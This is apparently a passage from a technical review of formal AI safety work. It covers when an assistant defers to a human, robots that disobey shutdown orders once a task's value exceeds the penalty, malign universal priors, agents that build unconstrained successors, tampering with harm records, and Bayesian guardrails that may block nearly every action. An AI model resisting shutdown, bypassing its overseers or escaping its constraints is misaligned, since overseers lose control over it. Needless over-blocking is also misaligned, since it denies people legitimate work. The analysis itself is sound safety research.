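If the assistant always asks, the human's best response is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, which gives an average of 1.75. The assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human, even though it shares her goal, has a correct prior and could ask without penalty. Its prior still matters, because if 90% of users actually had the new system, running old-version code without asking would lose 0.6 on average.

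Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows nothing the human doesn't can always defer without loss, and that an assistant never needs to defer if the human knows nothing it doesn't. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In one example, telling the human more about her system raised the best average result from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant then asked about only one of the two types of code instead of both. Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send a limited number of extra messages, can also make it defer less. But if it can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. Garber and colleagues keep the assumption that asking the human carries no penalty, which they say Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 to be necessary for the original result.

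### Uncertainty and incomplete preferences

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that learns what a human wants from her choices between pairs of options. The robot starts with a Gaussian-process prior over her *utility function*, the value she places on each option, and after learning from her choices it acts, does nothing or defers to her. They prove that when the human sometimes errs, the robot will defer only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility. If deferring carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

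Benavoli and colleagues checked this with 1,000 simulated humans, each of whom supplied 30 noisy choices. A robot that used only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximations to the full posterior sometimes did, and the choice of approximation made little difference. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, robots with a single best estimate were very obedient at first. The results differ because those robots had already received an order, while Benavoli and colleagues' robot must decide whether a further answer is worth having. A robot that treats its estimate as certain expects to gain nothing from another answer, so it does not defer.

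Under the theorem, a robot defers to a human who errs only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will defer. The robot that gave the bad case a probability of 0.001 was uncertain, and it still acted without asking. The proof assumes that the robot and the human both know the correct prior, so it doesn't cover a robot whose Gaussian process is badly chosen.

Benavoli and colleagues' second result concerns people who can't rank their options. A patient may find that neither a longer life nor a less painful one is clearly better. If a questionnaire forces her to choose, she may answer differently on different days, and the robot will wrongly conclude that she makes mistakes and that it has less reason to defer to her. The remedy is to let her say that she can't rank the options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions for her instead of one. Developers commonly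 train language models on forced choices of this kind.

Benavoli and colleagues' last result concerns obeying an order to shut down. If disobeying carries a penalty of 1,000 points, a robot that expects more than 1,000 points from finishing its task will disobey. They propose giving the shutdown order absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it, which is what "non-Archimedean" means in their title. A robot built this way would obey even if its prior estimate of the task's value were far too high. But it would still have to recognise the order, which Carey's robot could not do if it confused shutting down with some other action.

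## AIXI and its cautious successors: priors over all computable worlds

A car whose prior leaves out carsickness can't learn about it from its passenger's orders. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that avoids such gaps by including every hypothesis a computer program can express, with more weight on shorter programs. If the world follows computable laws, the true hypothesis is in this class, and nobody has to decide which hypotheses to consider. An agent's behaviour can still depend entirely on what its designers count as a short program.

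### Every program, weighted by length

The construction uses a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, with each program written as a string of zeros and ones. If the shortest program for a hypothesis has K bits (its *Kolmogorov complexity*), the hypothesis gets a weight of about 2^−K, the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. A 20-bit hypothesis therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. Programs can use random numbers, so the class also includes hypotheses such as "this action does harm once in 1,000 uses".

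An agent with this prior learns to predict well. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The agent's forecast is an average that includes the true hypothesis, so it always gives the data at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives them. The agent's total log score therefore never falls more than ln(1/w) behind that of the true hypothesis, so the expected sum over all time of the squared errors in its next-step probabilities is at most ln(1/w). If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, ln(1/w) is about 693, so on average the agent's probabilities are wrong by 0.1 or more on at most 69,300 steps.

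Confidence about the distant future can take much longer to build. Suppose an agent gives probability one half to a world that is safe forever, and spreads the other half over worlds in which disaster strikes at step k = 2, 3 and so on, with weights proportional to 1/(k ln²k). After a million safe steps, the agent puts the risk on the next step at about 1 in 400 million, but it still gives a probability of about 3% to disaster striking eventually. Under Solomonoff's prior, such long-run confidence can grow more slowly than any computable function, according to *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026).

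Nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever produce the data. A computable version can limit the length and running time of the programs. In the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one commenter points out that such a predictor still does nearly as well as any program within the limits. Another replies that our own universe takes far too long to simulate, so a time limit will usually exclude it, which again leaves the true hypothesis out of the prior.

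### From prediction to action

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that uses this kind of prior to make decisions. After each action, it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It updates its probabilities for all computable environments, then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward, giving later rewards less weight. The *value* of a plan is this expected reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI has no separate risk threshold, so harm affects its decisions only by lowering the reward.

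The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly the universal machine, it is written for. A program for one machine will run on another if a translator is put in front of it, so changing machines changes the length K of any shortest program by at most the length of a translator. This has a limited effect on prediction. With a 1,000-bit translator, the bound on total squared error rises by at most 693.

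*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI may never recover from a bad prior. Unlike a predictor, which sees the next observation whatever it forecast, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can keep it from ever collecting the data that would correct the prior.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's main example starts with any ordinary universal prior and any computable *policy*, a rule that picks an action in every situation. The policy could be to do nothing. They then construct an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The *dogmatic prior* gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies every weight in the ordinary prior by ε/2, where ε is a small number, so the true environment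 still has a weight above zero.

Suppose ε is 0.01. Once the weights are scaled to add up to one, the punishing environment has a probability of 99%. Departing from the policy is worth 0 in that environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 0.0099. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to be worth more than 0.01, even if some other action would earn a reward of 1 every time.

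Data don't correct this, because the punishing environment and the ordinary prior give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows the policy. The likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, so the 99% never changes, and the estimated risk of trying anything else comes entirely from the prior. A single departure that earned a reward would rule out the punishing environment, but the agent never departs. Its forecasts about the policy it follows still converge to the truth, so checking its calibration would not reveal the problem.

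In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, but the policy it follows gets only every third bit right. The agent therefore averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof by pairing each environment with a punishing version that has much more weight than the original.

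Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural programming language, so it is hard to dismiss these priors for relying on unnatural ones, though Leike and Hutter agree that they do. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but found that the weights do not converge. One could require short translations to and from a reference machine, but someone would have to choose the reference. A dogmatic machine can also be close to an ordinary one. With ε at 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one.

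Exploring more would expose the false threat, but it is also dangerous. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a 2021 proof that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign" even without a contrived language. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* later developed the argument in more detail.

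Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them. The inhabitants could work out that a predictor elsewhere might be using a universal prior that includes their universe as a hypothesis. If they cared about the predictor's world, they could try to control their universe's output. They would reproduce the predictor's data exactly until an important decision, then produce a false forecast to get the decision they want.

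Such a hypothesis might outweigh the correct one. The correct hypothesis has to specify the laws of our universe and then the place in it where the data come from, such as one camera on Earth, which could take many bits. The rival also has to specify laws and a rule for reading an output, but the inhabitants of its universe can put their message where a simple rule would find it. They can also target predictors whose decisions matter. As an invented example, suppose the two sets of laws are equally simple, and the correct hypothesis needs 50 further bits while the rival needs 40. The rival then has 1,024 times the weight. Nobody knows the real figures. The two hypotheses predict the same data until the false forecast arrives, so no earlier evidence can distinguish them.

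Michael Cohen disputed this, and the two continued the argument in the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Cohen's main objection is that the inhabitants can't learn how their universe produces its output. Suppose the machine that runs it has 80 output instructions, and each could equally well write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. There are then 3^80 possible rules, so a civilisation that picks one at random has a 1 in 3^80 chance of being right, a penalty of about 127 bits. Intelligence doesn't improve the guess, because nothing inside the universe provides evidence about the rule.

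Cohen also doubts that sensible agents would try. Christiano suggests that a civilisation could make the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which would add just 7 bits to the hypothesis. Cohen replies that agents with goals don't normally decide such questions at random. If every step needs a few extra bits to override reasonable behaviour, a program that favours important predictors directly may be shorter than one that produces a civilisation to do it.

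Christiano answers that the inhabitants don't have to guess the whole rule. Most rules produce garbage and can be ignored, and a civilisation could influence many of the rest at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or controlling the highest-energy events in its universe. A randomly chosen rule is also very unlikely to read one particular camera, so the honest hypothesis loses much of its prior probability too. This is a good answer to the claim that the attempt is impossible, but the outcome still depends on which of two quantities is larger, and nobody can estimate them.

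*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed. Solomonoff's prior doesn't assume that its data come from a sensor attached to a thinking being. They could equally come from the inside of a star, so the honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify the source. A universe full of intelligent life may provide that information in few bits. But the argument also requires a simple universe where intelligence evolves fairly early, has enormous computing power and cares a great deal about influencing other universes. The malign hypothesis also loses weight as important moments pass without interference. The author guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

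### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, change how the agent uses its posterior. They also give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fixed fraction β.
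2. It finds the plan with the highest value in the worst of these models. This value is its pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. If the result beats the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

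Suppose three world-models have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and only the third predicts that a new action will be ruinous. With β at 0.95 the agent keeps the first two and may take the action, but with β at 0.99 it keeps all three and avoids it. This method takes the worst case over models within a single prior, whereas some others take it over several priors.

If the true world and the mentor's true policy are both among the agent's models, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives 1/2. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, but the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

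The safety theorem concerns any event E that hasn't happened yet and that a program can recognise quickly enough from the history. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world, and c is the prior weight of a twin world divided by w. The twin is identical to the true world until E happens, after which every reward is zero.

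The twin works like the punishing environment in the dogmatic prior. Until E happens, both worlds give the data the same probability, so evidence can't reduce the twin's weight relative to the true world's. The true world's posterior probability is also unlikely to fall far below its prior, so the agent keeps the twin among its models if β is close enough to 1. Any plan that would cause E then has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent has to choose another plan or ask. Cohen and Hutter thus keep an agent away from anything unprecedented by using a threat that data can't refute, the same kind that traps the agent in Leike and Hutter's example.

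The bound requires extreme pessimism. Suppose the true world takes only 20 bits to describe and the twin takes 10 more. To keep the probability of failure below 1%, 1 − β has to be about 1 in 100 billion, and a realistic world would take far more than 20 bits. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long initial period and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which could make w quite large. But this doesn't improve c, because a period in which E doesn't happen doesn't help distinguish the true world from its twin. In the example, 1 − β would still have to be about 1 in 100,000, even with w close to 1.

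The agent is also intractable for any rich class of models, and its performance guarantee holds only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent averages over its models, as AIXI does, but its prior allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number, even though real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and, according to its prior, could lose a great deal.

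If p is the probability that every reward from now on will be −L, the value of the agent's best plan is at most

1 − (L + 1) × p

Control passes to a mentor whenever this value is −1 or less, which must happen once p reaches 2 ÷ (L + 1). L therefore sets a risk threshold. If L is 1,999, a 0.1% probability of permanent ruin is enough to stop the agent acting on its own.

There may be several mentors. One of them acts for a single step whenever the value is too low. The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor at random times, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so that it can learn what the mentors know. These turns become rarer but longer. If the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, then at step one million it has a 1% chance of starting a turn, and each turn lasts about 230 steps, so mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time. At step one trillion, they would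 be in control about 4% of the time.

The first theorem, on performance, bounds the expected number of steps at which the agent's prospects are worse than the best mentor's by more than a fixed amount. Over the first T steps, this number grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε) for any positive ε, so these steps become a vanishing share of the total. Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as regret of order T^(2/3+ε). The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so if the agent has already broken something beyond repair, the mentor starts with it broken too.

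The true world's prior weight, w, enters this theorem through ln(1/w), so a poor prior does much less damage than in Cohen and Hutter's safety bound. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic prior divides the true world's weight by 200, which adds only 5.3 to ln(1/w). The mentors' random turns provide the missing exploration. As soon as a mentor departs from the dogmatic policy and earns a reward, that reward rules out the punishing environment.

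The constants are much less encouraging. With one mentor, L at 1,999 and a true world of 1,000 bits, the largest term in the bound is about 11 billion times T^(2/3). Until T passes 10^30 steps, that is more than T itself, so the bound is uninformative. The agent might do far better than this, but the theorem doesn't prove it. One step of the proof applies the bound on next-step errors to forecasts of the entire future, where it can fail, as the example of eventual disaster shows. Limiting that step to the length of a mentor's turn appears to repair the proof. This adds a factor of about ln T, which leaves the order T^(2/3+ε) unchanged.

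The second theorem concerns safety. Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that can recognise an event E from the history, and let C be a constant that depends on the universal machine. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent's own plan never causes E until a mentor has caused it. The proof again uses worlds that match the data until E happens, but pay −L for ever afterwards. A simple event makes for a short program, so these worlds have enough weight to pull the value down to −1. The caution also outlasts the first occurrence. If L is far above the minimum, E must happen many times before the agent will cause it.

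This guarantee is certain, not just probable. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's, it doesn't depend on the weight of the true world, though it does depend on the choice of machine, through C and K(E). Each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the L required, which roughly quadruples the largest term in the performance bound. If K(E) + C is 100, L has to be about 10^30. A catastrophe that takes a long program to recognise may therefore need an L so large that the mentors make nearly all the decisions.

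Ebtekar and Cohen list several other limitations. The agent isn't computable, and they say only experiments can show whether an approximation would strike a useful balance between safety and performance. The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it will also avoid a simple but unprecedented success that none of its mentors can achieve. Its safety depends on the mentors never causing the catastrophe themselves, even when they take over in a situation the agent or another mentor created.

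The agent might also build a successor that lacks its constraints, and a mentor might be unable to stop the successor by taking control of the original agent. The second theorem would cover this if a short enough program could recognise when an agent is building a successor, but an agent can do so in many ways, and some may look like ordinary work.

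## The Bayesian guardrail: bounding harm under the unknown true theory

In the last section, caution was part of how an agent chose its own actions. A *guardrail* instead checks actions proposed by a separate system. It estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds the risk threshold. The proposing system could be almost anything, including an AI whose goals nobody understands, provided that it can't act without passing the check.

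Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out what such a check could guarantee. They call each hypothesis about the world a *theory*. The "oracle" is an idealised system that knows the exact posterior probability of every theory and the probability of harm under each one. Nobody knows which theory is true, so they try to calculate a number that the true theory's probability of harm is unlikely to exceed. The designers don't have to write a rule that separates harmful outcomes from harmless ones, but they do need a source of data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to later work.

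### Why an average can hide the truth

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold rival theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but no one knows which. If the committee decides by majority vote whether an action is harmful, it can approve a harmful action when the right member is outvoted. If it instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate can't be lower than the right member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the posterior has to determine which theories' estimates to consider.

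Suppose four theories remain, and the risk threshold is 5%.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The average probability of harm, the sum of the last column, is about 0.038, so a guardrail that uses this average allows the action. But if theory D is true, the action causes harm nine times in ten.

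If the posterior is right, the average is an accurate estimate of the risk. D will be true in 2% of such cases, and harm will follow in 3.8% of them. An agent that trusts its prior and sets its threshold by the stakes should use the average, which would still have blocked this action at a threshold of 1 in 10,000. The argument for a stricter rule is that D's 2% comes partly from a prior that may be hard to defend even to within a factor of ten. If D's posterior should have been 20%, with the extra weight taken from A, the average would also be about 20%.

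In a blog post from earlier in 2024, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposed rejecting an action if any single theory's product exceeds a threshold. This rule is laxer than one that applies the same threshold to the average, because one term of the sum can't be larger than the whole sum. The later paper uses the product only to choose a theory, then takes that theory's own probability of harm as the estimate.

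### Independent observations

The paper's Proposition 3.3 uses this method for observations that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In the table, D has the largest product, so the estimate is 0.9 and the guardrail blocks the action.

The proposition requires a *countable* list of distinct theories, one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the true theory must have a prior above zero. Then, with probability one, there is some number N such that after N observations the estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

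The proof first shows that the posterior converges to the truth. A 1949 theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob says that this happens with probability one if nature draws the true theory at random from the prior. Any exceptions must therefore have a total prior probability of zero, so a theory with a prior above zero can't be an exception. From some point on, the true theory T has a higher posterior than any other. Let S be the theory with the largest product, so that

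P(S | data) × harm(S) ≥ P(T | data) × harm(T)

T's posterior is at least as high as S's, so this can hold only if S's probability of harm is at least as high as T's.

The prior affects how large N is. Each observation raises the logarithm of the odds for T over a rival by, on average, the *relative entropy* between the two, which measures how easily they can be distinguished using data. The earlier agent gives the true rate of harm, 1 in 1,000, a prior of one in a million and otherwise believes the rate is 1 in 100,000. The guardrail's estimate therefore starts at 1 in 100,000, a hundred times too low. It switches to the right value after about 2,500 trials on average, and by then the action will typically have done harm two or three times. The proposition doesn't give a value for N, and nobody watching the guardrail can tell whether it has passed N.

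### Observations of any kind

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The posterior probability of the true theory may then never approach 1, but Bengio and colleagues show that it is unlikely to fall very far.

Let p be the current posterior of T. Let T(z) be the probability that T gives to the next observation z, and M(z) the probability that the agent's averaged forecast gives it. Bayes' rule multiplies p by T(z)/M(z), so it multiplies 1/p by M(z)/T(z). If T is true, the average new value of 1/p is

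(1/p) × (the sum over z of T(z) × M(z)/T(z)) = (1/p) × (the sum over z of M(z)) ≤ 1/p

The true probabilities cancel, and the forecast's probabilities add up to at most 1, so 1/p never rises on average, whatever the agent does. Such a quantity is called a *supermartingale*.

For example, suppose a coin is fair under T and lands heads 90% of the time under a rival theory, and each theory has a posterior of one half, so 1/p is 2. A head raises 1/p to 2.8 and a tail lowers it to 1.2. If the coin is fair, the expected value of 1/p after the flip is still 2.

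*Ville's inequality*, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how high such a quantity can climb. If the quantity is never negative and starts at W, the probability that it ever reaches k times W is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price never rises on average. If the price had more than a 1/k chance of reaching k times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell if it reached that price, and profit on average, which is impossible.

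Here W is one divided by the prior of T. If δ is the chance of failure the designer will accept, setting k to 1/δ gives Proposition 4.2: with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of T never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if the prior of T is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 0.05, its posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 1 in 20,000. The bound holds for all times at once, so running the check more often doesn't weaken it.

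No general argument could do much better. Suppose T gives the first observation a probability of 5%, a rival theory gives it a probability of 100%, and the two make identical predictions from then on. If T is true, this observation occurs one time in 20. If T's prior was small, its posterior then falls by a factor of almost 20 and never recovers.

In Proposition 4.3, this leads to a first bound on the probability of harm, which is the largest product in the table divided by δ times the prior of T. If each of the four theories has a prior of 1/4 and δ is 0.05, the bound is 0.018 ÷ 0.0125, or 1.44. This bound is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

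Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 do better by discarding implausible theories. The guardrail ranks the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest and keeps a running total. It retains a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total at that point, and takes the highest probability of harm among the theories it retains. If

α < δ × (the prior of T)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The proof is short. T's posterior stays at or above δ times its prior, and so above α. The running total is at most 1, so the guardrail always retains T, and the highest probability of harm in a set that contains T can't be lower than T's own.

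### The choice of α

In the example, the running totals are 0.6, 0.9, 0.98 and 1. C's posterior is about 8% of the running total at its rank, and D's is 2%. The last two columns show the lowest probability, calculated before any data arrive, that the guardrail always retains the true theory. This is 1 − α/p, where p is the true theory's prior.

| α | Theories retained | Estimated risk | Guarantee if the truth's prior was 1/4 | Guarantee if the truth's prior was 1/100 |
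|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B | 0.01 | 60% | None |
| 0.05 | A, B, C | 0.2 | 80% | None |
| 0.01 | A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 96% | None |

Given the same evidence and posterior, a guardrail with a 5% threshold allows the action when α is 0.1 and blocks it when α is 0.05. The safe value of α depends on the prior weight of the true theory, and a designer can't determine that weight without knowing which theory is true.

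If the list of theories is finite, the designer can set α to the smallest prior weight in the list. In an infinite list, the weights must shrink towards zero because they add up to 1, so no single α is small enough for every theory. The designer then has to assume some minimum weight for the true theory.

### Harm and the record of harm

A guardrail learns about harm from some record of it, such as a sensor reading or a person's report. Let T be a theory that correctly predicts harm, and let R be a theory that predicts whether the record will show harm. While the record is accurate, T and R make the same predictions, so their prior odds don't change. If the recording ever fails, the data will fit R better, and T may lose most of its posterior probability. The guardrail could then treat unrecorded harm as harmless.

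Proposition 4.5 offers some protection. As α approaches zero, the probability that the guardrail retains both T and R until the first failure approaches 1. If T also counts tampering with the record as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, but only if the prior included T.

The mathematics also assumes that each theory comes with a probability of harm. For a theory stored inside a large neural network, obtaining that probability may take most of the effort. A network might predict every camera image perfectly without anyone being able to tell whether it represents a harm that the camera doesn't show. Alignment researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio and colleagues suggest describing harm in ordinary language and keeping several interpretations of the description in the posterior. That should make the guardrail less likely to rely on a wrong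 one, but at least one of the interpretations has to be right.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated *bandit*, a slot machine with several arms that pay different amounts. Theirs has ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and each pull adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. Because the arms share features, the agent learns something about the other arms from every pull.

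The bandit explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit, which the researchers set at about the average reward of the best arm in a typical game. The most profitable arms are therefore usually the most dangerous, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety. The agent picks arms at random but favours those that look profitable, so it is about 2.7 times as likely to pick an arm that seems two points better than another. A game lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 games and varied the risk threshold.

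| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true theory (possible only in a simulation) | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Proposition 3.3 | Few | Low |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
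| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the average |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early explosions cut the games short |

With a threshold of 10%, many games end in an explosion even when the guardrail uses the true theory, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Keeping the risk over a whole game below 1% would require a threshold of about 0.04% per pull.

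The new guardrails did not clearly beat the plain average, which is also easier to compute. But the experiment was unlikely to show an advantage, because it included no cases where the prior was wrong, which are the cases a cautious rule is meant for. The researchers drew the hidden lists from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the prior always gave the true list the right weight, and the posterior average was the correct probability of harm.

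The theorem's guarantee also requires a very small α here. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee above about 0.001. In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random with no guardrail and no explosions, and the researchers measured how often the estimate from Proposition 4.5 was at least as high as the true risk. At larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. That high rate came from the safer arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the estimate at large α was usually too low.

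### When the true theory is missing

The bounds all assume realizability, and Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen without it. A coin is fair, but the prior gives equal weight to two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5.

After 400 tosses of a fair coin, heads or tails will lead by 20 or more about a third of the time. A lead of 20 gives odds of 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1, in favour of one of the wrong coins. More tosses don't help, because the lead keeps returning to zero and growing again in one direction or the other. The agent therefore becomes nearly certain of each wrong coin in turn, infinitely often.

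The harm bound fails too. Suppose an action does harm if the next toss is heads, so its true risk is 50%. When tails lead by 12 or more, the 60% coin has less than 1% of the posterior, so a guardrail with α at 0.01 discards it and estimates the risk at 40%. After 400 tosses, tails have a lead this large about 29% of the time. If one of the two coins had been the true one, the same α would have guaranteed, with at least 98% probability, that the estimate was no lower than the true risk.

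If the data are independent and one theory on the list predicts them better than all the others, the posterior settles on that theory. The theory can still be badly wrong about situations the data don't cover, such as fog.

Requiring a countable list also rules out some ordinary priors. A beta distribution over rates of harm gives every exact rate zero probability, so no α above zero is small enough. A designer could replace it with a grid of 1,000 rates, but the true rate would almost certainly fall between two of them. Other theorems guarantee that the posterior converges to the truth for smooth families with a fixed number of parameters. Which truths a posterior converges to is a delicate question for richer uncountable classes, and Bengio and colleagues point to work on it by David Freedman and Persi Diaconis from the 1960s to the 1980s.

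*SafeCommit* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act on stored memories, is more explicit about the possibility that the true world is missing from the system's candidates. The agent takes an action only if it is safe in every possible world that the agent has retained. The guarantee comes from conformal calibration, so it doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true world. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the true world is not among the candidates, and that calibration retains it at least 99% of the time when it is. The probability of an unsafe action is then at most 5% plus 1% of the remaining 95%, or about 6%.

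The same correction would work for Proposition 4.5. With a 5% chance that the true theory is missing and δ at 0.05, the guarantee falls from 95% to about 90%. Someone still has to estimate the chance that the true theory is missing. For a routine task, a developer might count how often the system overlooked the truth in the past, but no such record exists for a theory of the whole world.

### Theories that forbid everything

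A guardrail can also fail by blocking too much, which is the first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list. For any dataset, however large, some simple theories fit the data but wrongly predict harm from a harmless action. For example, a theory might match the leading one except for an added clause that makes pressing a certain button fatal. Both theories fit the data equally well until somebody presses the button. If the clause takes 14 bits to write, a prior that halves a theory's weight for each extra bit leaves the longer theory with 1/16,384 of the leading theory's weight. That is more than the α of 0.00005 that the bandit required, so a guardrail with that α would never allow the button to be pressed.

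Bengio's blog post proposed a prior similar to Solomonoff's. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, a 95% guarantee requires α to be less than 0.05 × 2^−1000. With α that small, a version of the true theory that wrongly predicts harm can be about 1,000 bits longer and still block an action, even when the true theory dominates the posterior. Those extra bits can encode about 125 characters of text, which is enough to rule out almost any action.

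Cohen and Hutter's idea of using the posterior from a long period of learning as the new prior has the same drawback here as it had for their agent. If the leading theory has half the weight by then, α can be as high as 0.025, and the guardrail discards the paranoid version. But if the button really is fatal, the paranoid version is the true theory, and the guardrail still discards it. Any α that permits harmless novelties therefore also permits some catastrophes.

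Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen later built this remedy into their agent. If a mentor presses the button and survives, that refutes the paranoid theory. But the mentor needs some other reason to believe the button is safe, such as knowing who built it.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 framework that Bengio helped to write, one commenter asks, "If we're conservative over a million models, how will we ever do anything?" The commenter also wonders why five models sampled from a posterior should be any better than an ensemble of five ordinary networks. Another view in the discussion is that Bayesian methods may make bad generalisation less likely, or at least easier to detect. The experiments on corrupted photographs give some support to the commenter's doubts, since Bayesian averages did worse there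 than ordinary ensembles. A full posterior would include theories with a weight of one in a thousand, which an ensemble of five will usually miss. This is a clear advantage, but those theories are also the most likely to make the guardrail block almost every action.

Blocking an action is not always safe either. An autopilot that refuses every manoeuvre during an engine failure will crash the plane. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later design from Bengio's group, therefore compares the expected harm of answering with that of not answering, using probabilities that still come from a posterior. It withholds the answer if answering would raise the log odds of harm by more than a set amount. On this scale, a rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 counts as much as a rise from 10% to about 53%, so the rule remains strict about rare harms.

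### Approximating the oracle

A computer can calculate the posterior exactly for 1,024 theories, but not for anything like a theory of the world. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose *amortised inference*, which means training a neural network to output the required probabilities directly. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio stresses that such estimates improve with more computing power and don't need unlimited data. If so, progress in AI could make the guardrail safer as well as making agents more dangerous. But extra computing power only brings the network closer to the posterior that the prior and the data imply. The network would reproduce theory D's 2% more accurately, but that 2% would still depend just as much on the prior. Bengio writes in the same post that the bounds assume "a sufficiently broad prior".

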